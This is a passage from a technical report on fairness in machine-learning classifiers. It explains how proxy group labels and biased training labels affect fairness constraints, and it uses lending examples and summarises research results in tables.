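Let D be the true gap, Ŷ the decision, b the probability of belonging to A, and G a variable that is 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B. Elzayn and colleagues' Proposition 1, written for acceptance rates, is

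weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Ŷ, G | b)] / Var(G)

regression estimate = D + E[Cov(Ŷ, b | G)] / Var(b).

The first covariance is positive if the classifier favors members of A over members of B who have the same probability of belonging to A, such as their neighbors. The second is positive if, within each group, the classifier favors people with a higher probability of belonging to A, such as those who live in A's neighborhoods. If both covariances have the same sign, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The weighted estimate is the lower of the two if both covariances are positive and the higher if both are negative. For true positive rates, the calculation includes only qualified people.

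Three lenders show why the signs matter. In a neighborhood that is 85% A, the first lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. In a neighborhood that is 85% B, it approves 50% of A and 30% of B. The other two lenders appeared in the previous section.

| Lender | First covariance | Second covariance | Weighted estimate | True gap | Regression estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favors A among neighbors and favors A's neighborhood | Positive | Positive | 17 points | 27 points | 34 points |
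| Favors A among neighbors, treats neighborhoods alike | Positive | Zero | 10 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Favors B among neighbors, favors A's neighborhood | Negative | Positive | 18 points | 10 points | 115 points |

A developer can determine the signs of the covariances from a sample of people whose true groups are known, if the sample is large enough to distinguish the covariances from zero. The probabilities and decisions alone are not enough. The same sample can show whether the probabilities are right on average. If people assigned a 70% probability of belonging to A belong to it only 60% of the time, the developer can correct the probabilities first.

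Elzayn and colleagues set up two problems. In the first, the developer finds the most accurate classifier whose regression estimate is at most a chosen tolerance and whose covariances are both zero or positive. The second reverses the signs, so the regression estimate must be at least the negative of the tolerance and the covariances must both be zero or negative. The developer solves both and keeps the more accurate classifier, computing the regression estimate from the whole dataset and the covariances from the small sample. Without constraints on both covariances, a classifier could meet the limit on the regression estimate and still have a large gap in the opposite direction.

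The researchers tested this on voter records from six southern states where voters report their race. The models predicted who voted in 2016, and the groups were Black and non-Black voters. The method could use the recorded race of 1,500 of the 150,000 people. The first task was to measure ordinary models' disparities in acceptance rates, true positive rates and false positive rates. Allowing for sampling error, the method's range contained the true disparity in every test and almost always showed which group was worse off. Kallus and colleagues' ranges, which don't use a sample of true groups, also contained the true disparity but were 3.8 times as wide on average.

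The researchers trained models on the Florida records, using three fairness measures and tolerances of 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. With their method, the average disparity over ten runs was within the tolerance in all 12 combinations. It was never within the tolerance when they applied the constraint to only the 1,500 people of known race, and it was only once with Serena Wang and colleagues' method, which doesn't cover demographic parity. The new method was often about as accurate as the others, but less accurate when the constraint was on false positive rates. This is the best evidence that a proxy constraint can control a true disparity, because the proxy's errors came from real names and addresses. However, the data were on voter turnout, and the researchers could draw their 1,500 people at random. Applicants who volunteer their race to a lender may differ from those who don't.

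### Fourteen classifiers compared

Ghosh and colleagues compared 14 classifiers on four datasets, with sex as the group. Two had no fairness constraint, seven were ordinary fairness methods, three were designed to handle errors in group membership, and two never used group membership. They changed the recorded sex of a randomly chosen 10% to 90% of people, then measured disparities using the correct sex.

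The three methods designed to handle errors in group membership did no better as a class. The two by Serena Wang and colleagues were inaccurate. The one by Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro did consistently well, but so did a simple reweighting of the training data and the reductions approach, neither of which allows for such errors. Adversarially reweighted learning, which does not use anyone's sex and gives more weight to the kinds of people the model gets wrong, also did consistently well.

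The success of the reductions approach fits Lamy and colleagues' theorem, since random errors do little harm when a constraint is close to exact and the classifier doesn't use the group to make decisions. But the comparison is a weak test of how well methods use a proxy. Most classifiers still appeared fair when half of the recorded sexes were wrong, even though the records then contain no information about sex. In two of the datasets, even the unconstrained models had roughly equal odds.

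The fairness measure could also hide disparities because it averages the difference in true positive rates and the difference in false positive rates, so opposite differences cancel out. A classifier whose true positive rate is 0.1 higher for women and whose false positive rate is 0.1 lower for women would get a perfect score. Ghosh and colleagues caution that a developer still needs some good group data to check a method that doesn't use any in training.

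The table lists what each method requires and how a developer might check whether it has failed. Most of these checks need at least a small sample of people whose true group is known.

| Method | Data needed | Assumption about the proxy | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the proxy as the true group | Proxy groups | Constraining the proxy groups changes the classifier much as constraining the true groups would | A sample with true groups shows a gap that the proxy groups don't |
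| Tighten the tolerance | Proxy groups and their error rates | Errors are random within each true group | The proxy's error rates differ between accepted and rejected people in the same true group |
| Solve for the true rates | Proxy groups and the probability of each kind of error | Errors are random within each true group | The same difference in error rates, or estimated true rates below 0 or above 1 |
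| Prepare for the worst case | Proxy groups and a limit on their errors | The true groups are within the limit | The classifier is hardly more accurate than giving everyone the same answer, or a sample shows more errors than the limit allows |
| Build a proxy for the task | People with known groups and outcomes, to train the proxy | It gives the right group totals for every classifier under consideration | During the proxy's training, its totals stay wrong for some classifier |
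| Use a small sample of true groups | Membership probabilities for everyone and true groups for some | Probabilities are right on average, and the two covariances have the same sign | The covariances have opposite signs in a new sample, or the sample is too small to tell |

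## What proxy constraints do when the labels are also wrong

If a lender has prejudiced labels and no record of race, constraining its classifier on proxy groups generally won't correct for the labels. If the proxy constraint works perfectly, the lender gets the same classifier that a constraint on the true groups would have produced, including whatever disparity the wrong labels leave in it. If it works imperfectly, the result can be better or worse than that, but any improvement comes by chance from the proxy's errors.

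### How the two faults combine

Suppose that within each true group, the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to people's labels and to the classifier's decisions. Let c_A be the share of proxy group A's recorded positives who really belong to A, and c_B the share of proxy group B's recorded positives who really belong to A. Each proxy group's recorded true positive rate is then a weighted average of the true groups' recorded rates, so

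gap between proxy groups = (c_A − c_B) × recorded gap between true groups.

Combining this with the earlier formula for wrong labels gives

true gap = (gap between proxy groups) / (c_A − c_B) + (1 − s_A)(TPR_A − FPR_A) − (1 − s_B)(TPR_B − FPR_B),

where s_A and s_B are the shares of each true group's recorded positives who are truly positive. A constraint on proxy groups sets the first term to zero. The other two terms are the residual unfairness from the labels, and they are the same as if the lender had known everyone's group.

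In the lenient labels case, group A has 625 recorded positives and group B has 500. A proxy that classifies 85% of each group correctly puts 531 of A's positives and 75 of B's in proxy group A, so A's share of the positives there, c_A, is 0.876. Proxy group B gets 94 of A's positives and 425 of B's, so A's share there, c_B, is 0.181. Because these shares differ by 0.695, the recorded rates can be equal in the proxy groups only if they are equal in the true groups. If A's decisions stay as they are, the true gap is again 0.12, the same gap that a constraint on the true groups leaves.

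Developers usually tolerate a small gap. If they allow a gap of 0.02 between the proxy groups, the recorded gap between the true groups can reach 0.02/0.695 = 0.029, and the true gap can reach 0.149. Tightening the tolerance, as Lamy and colleagues propose, removes the extra 0.009 but leaves the 0.12.

The result changes if the lender sets a separate threshold for each proxy group, because decisions then depend on the proxy's mistakes. Starting from the best classifier, the lender would equalize the recorded rates by accepting only 89% of the strong files in proxy group B. The true positive rates would be 0.79 for A and 0.73 for B, a gap of 0.06 instead of 0.12.

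The best classifier had no gap until the constraint created one, and the proxy made that gap smaller only by weakening the constraint. With a random proxy, the constraint would have created no gap, since both proxy groups would have had the same recorded rate from the start. Now suppose a lender does mistreat group B, accepting only 60% of its strong files. With the same lenient labels, lowering A's acceptance rate until the recorded rates match leaves a gap of 0.08 if the lender knows the true groups and 0.19 if it uses thresholds for proxy groups. A lender can't tell from the recorded labels which of these situations it is in.

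### Where a proxy constraint still works

When labelers' only errors are positives missed at random within each group, equal opportunity on the recorded labels is already the right constraint, and a good proxy can enforce it. In the missed positives case, c_A − c_B is 0.677, so a tolerance of 0.02 on the gap between proxy groups keeps the true gap below 0.03.

A lender can also correct the labels by proxy group, without knowing anyone's true group. Each proxy group mixes people whose labels are wrong at different rates, so the lender needs the average error rate in each proxy group. In the lenient labels case, 82.5% of the recorded positives in proxy group A are truly qualified, and 96.4% in proxy group B, compared with 80% and 100% in the true groups. An expert can estimate these averages by relabeling a random sample from each proxy group. With this correction, the best classifier's true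 positive rate is correctly estimated at 0.8 in both proxy groups. The lender can also use the averages in the corrected loss from Wang and colleagues.

The correction is slightly off when the classifier treats the true groups differently, because all the wrong labels in a proxy group belong to members of A. For the classifier that accepted all of A's strong files and 37.5% of its weak ones, the corrected rates imply a true gap of 0.078, but the actual gap is 0.075. Applying error rates from a study of the true groups to the proxy groups is a worse mistake. Using the true groups' 80% and 100% would give rates of 0.82 and 0.78 for the best classifier, showing a disparity that doesn't exist.

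Proxy groups are sometimes better than true groups for correcting labels. Jung's loan officers knew an applicant's sex only from the application, and a labeler who never meets an applicant may guess race from a surname. If labelers are lenient toward people who seem to belong to A, the error rates depend on apparent group membership, and a surname proxy may predict them more accurately than self-reported race.

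### Demographic parity as a target without labels

Demographic parity doesn't use labels, so a constraint on proxy groups can enforce it during training even when the labels are wrong, as long as the proxy's errors are unrelated to decisions. In the lenient labels case, the classifier that is most accurate on the recorded labels while satisfying demographic parity is the best classifier, and it has no gap in true positive rates.

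In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) studied a firm that knows everyone's group and sets a score threshold for each group. They worked out which fairness constraints still hold on the true outcomes after training on biased data.

| Fault in the data | Demographic parity | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed positives in the disadvantaged group | Holds | Holds | Fails |
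| Lenient labels in the advantaged group | Holds | Fails in general | Holds |
| Disadvantaged group's scores recorded too low | Fails | Fails in general | Fails in general |

The last row covers a different fault, in which the features are wrong. If one group's scores are too low in the training data but accurate when the firm uses the classifier, thresholds that gave equal acceptance rates in training will then give unequal ones.

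Even when demographic parity holds, missed positives lead the firm to raise its thresholds for both groups, so it turns away qualified people in each. Liao and Naghizadeh prove that when few members of the disadvantaged group are qualified, its threshold is more sensitive to small amounts of label bias under demographic parity than under equal opportunity. Accordingly, in their test on credit scores, demographic parity lost the firm more money than equal opportunity did. But without a constraint, even a fairly low rate of missed positives led the firm to reject every Black applicant, which all the constraints prevented.

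Demographic parity causes more mistakes when base rates differ. Suppose again that group B has only 250 strong files, so 350 of its members are qualified. The best classifier accepts 500 people from A and 250 from B and makes 400 mistakes. Equalizing acceptance rates adds 150 mistakes, whether the lender accepts 250 of B's weak files or rejects 250 of A's strong ones. Accepting the weak files gives true positive rates of 0.8 for A and 0.71 for B, while rejecting the strong ones gives 0.4 and 0.57, which reverses the disparity.

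Better features can't remove this cost entirely. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their base rates. A group's error rate is at least the distance between its acceptance rate and its base rate, and demographic parity gives both groups the same acceptance rate, which can't match both base rates if they differ. Here the minimum sum is 0.15. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) shows that when base rates differ, groups can't have the same average score overall, among positives and among negatives, unless positives and negatives also score the same. A lender that chooses demographic parity because its labels are bad is therefore either relying on base rates being equal or accepting a gap in some other measure.

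Organizations can also apply demographic parity when they make the labels. They often ask several annotators to label each case and take the majority answer, hoping that individual mistakes will cancel out. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that a prejudice the annotators share can instead grow. Suppose every applicant is borderline, and each annotator independently passes 55% of group A and 45% of group B. The gap in pass rates is 10 points with one annotator, 19 points when 5 annotators vote, and 31 points when 15 vote.

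With enough competent annotators, the gap in the majority's labels approaches the gap in the true outcomes. If the competent ones are right at least 75% of the time and the rest could be wrong about everything, this requires more than two-thirds of the crowd to be competent. The proof also assumes that an annotator is equally accurate about qualified and unqualified people with the same features. Annotators who err only by rejecting qualified people, or only by accepting unqualified ones, don't fit that assumption.

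Singer and colleagues propose FairCrowd, a method that starts from the estimated probability that each person is truly positive given the annotators' answers. With two groups of equal size, it raises the cutoff from 50% for one group and lowers it by the same amount for the other, only as far as the chosen tolerance requires. Because a few yes-or-no answers can produce only a few distinct probabilities, many people may have a probability exactly at a cutoff, and the method decides those cases at random.

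FairCrowd was tested on three datasets, including 1,000 COMPAS defendants whom groups of 20 people had assessed. It was more accurate than a method that flips labels until acceptance rates match, especially when the tolerance was small. When it adjusted the majority's labels on the COMPAS cases, accuracy barely changed at any tolerance. The tests didn't measure gaps in true positive rates, and FairCrowd had data on everyone's group. If it used a proxy instead, its separate cutoffs would have the same weakness as any other thresholds set by proxy group.

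### Experiments close to the double fault

Very little direct evidence exists on proxy constraints with wrong labels, because researchers have mostly studied proxy groups and wrong labels separately. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey of methods for missing group data, Wang and colleagues define the label in the data as the ground truth. The closest experiments add errors to the labels and test methods that use no group data.

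Such methods usually give more weight to people the model gets wrong, on the theory that a neglected group will be among them. Wrong labels defeat this by making correct predictions look like mistakes. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) tested two of these methods on the Adult income data with randomly flipped training labels, then used correct labels to measure how well the models ranked women by income. One was adversarially reweighted learning, which did well in Ghosh and colleagues' comparison. The other was distributionally robust optimization, which concentrates on the largest errors wherever they occur. The researchers set it to protect any group making up at least 20% of the data. The two methods performed about equally until a fifth of the labels were wrong, after which distributionally robust optimization became much worse.

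Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, found a more severe failure. Their models classified photographs of birds as land birds or seabirds, and the groups were combinations of bird and background, such as land birds over water. The table shows accuracy in the worst group when the researchers flipped a random share of the retraining labels.

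| Method | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting with true groups | 91.6% | 90.9% | 88.3% |
| SELF, no groups in training | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| RAD, no groups in training | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% |
| SELF after cleaning the labels | 92.7% | 89.6% | 88.2% |
| RAD after cleaning the labels | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% |

The cleaning step replaces each label with the majority label among the most similar images. It worked well under favorable conditions, where errors were equally likely in both directions and in every group, and the underlying model had learned from correct labels. In the missed positives case, a majority vote among similar files from B would erase the group's correct "qualified" labels, just as a vote among models would. Stromberg and colleagues also warn against cleaning group labels this way, because training a model to recognize classes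 does little to make it place members of the same group close together.

Theoretical work does cover errors in both kinds of data. In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) consider an adversary that can replace a random fraction of the records with anything, including false labels, groups and features. They prove that no training method can guarantee a fair classifier in every such case, however much data it has. The adversary can even make the classifier very unfair while keeping it as accurate as possible. The danger grows as the smaller group shrinks. If a group makes up a tenth of the data, corrupting 1% of all records is enough to corrupt a tenth of that group.

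Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, reach a less pessimistic result by allowing classifiers to randomize. If an adversary controls a fraction α of the data, accuracy falls in proportion to α under demographic parity and to √α under equal opportunity. Ignoring constant factors, 1% corruption lowers accuracy by about 1 point under demographic parity and 10 points under equal opportunity. Real labelers and proxies are not adversaries, so both papers describe what could happen rather than what a lender should expect.

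### Which fault to repair first

For the lenient labels case, the table shows the largest true gap that a tolerance of 0.02 permits when the proxy's errors are random and the lender satisfies the constraint by lowering B's rate.

| | True groups | Proxy groups |
|---|---|---|
| Labels uncorrected | 0.140 | 0.149 |
| Labels corrected | 0.020 | 0.029 |

Replacing the proxy with everyone's true group reduces the gap by 0.009, and correcting the labels reduces it by 0.12. The lender should therefore work on the labels before the proxy, starting by finding out which kind of error they contain. If the errors are random missed positives, a lender that uses equal opportunity can improve the proxy without correcting the labels first. The lender should also start with the proxy if the proxy's errors are strongly related to decisions, since it then can't trust any comparison between groups.

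While the labels are uncorrected, the lender should also keep surnames, addresses and other proxy inputs out of the classifier. In experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, label errors did more harm when the classifier used features like these, which reveal group membership.

Correcting the labels and then applying an ordinary constraint doesn't always work. In *FR-Train*, Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020) flipped 10% of the training labels, all in one group, choosing the flips that would hurt accuracy most. They compared three approaches: applying a constraint directly, applying it after using a small clean sample to give suspect examples less weight, and FR-Train, which does both steps at once. FR-Train trains a classifier against two other models. One predicts a person's group from the classifier's decision, and the other distinguishes the classifier's decisions from the labels in the clean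 sample. The classifier is trained to make both tasks hard. The table shows the lower group's acceptance rate divided by the higher group's, followed by accuracy on correct labels.

| Method | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint added as a penalty | 0.79; 61% | 0.74; 80% |
| The same, after reweighting | 0.56; 65% | 0.82; 78% |
| Jiang and Nachum's method | 0.84; 67% | 0.76; 79% |
| The same, after reweighting | 0.87; 65% | 0.76; 79% |
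| FR-Train | 0.85; 67% | 0.85; 81% |

Reweighting the data first made the penalty method fairer on Adult but much less fair on COMPAS. FR-Train did best on Adult, but on COMPAS it was no better than Jiang and Nachum's method. The clean sample was only 5% the size of the training data, too small to train a good model alone. Roh and colleagues labeled it by averaging the answers of up to 11 online workers per person, and labels from the original records gave only slightly fairer results. Using workers' labels to correct for prejudice would be risky, because the workers may share it. FR-Train also used everyone's correct group, so the experiment tests wrong labels but not proxy groups.

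A lender that can afford a small sample should collect true outcomes and true groups for the same people. Suppose it gets both for a random 400 people, half from each group. If it measures the gap directly from the roughly 100 qualified people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.12, too wide to distinguish the gap of 0.12 from zero. But the lender can also use the sample to estimate how often the labels are wrong, and apply that estimate to the recorded rates from its full data. This roughly halves the margin of error if the label errors are random within each group.

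The same 400 people show how often the proxy misclassifies each group, to within about 5 percentage points, and whether it does so more often among those the lender accepts. Unlike separate samples of outcomes and groups, they can also show whether the proxy and the labels are wrong about the same people. If labelers are lenient toward everyone whose name suggests group A, about 4 of the 15 unqualified members of B whom the proxy puts in A will be labeled "qualified", whereas none will if the leniency depends on true group.

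Where the lender knows only some people's groups, guessing the rest may be worse than leaving them blank. *FairSplit* (2026) trained models on photographs of celebrities. Without a fairness method, the gap in acceptance rates between groups was 52.8 points. The paper's method reduced the gap to 28.0 points when 30% of the group labels were missing, but the gap was 53.1 points when 30% were wrong.
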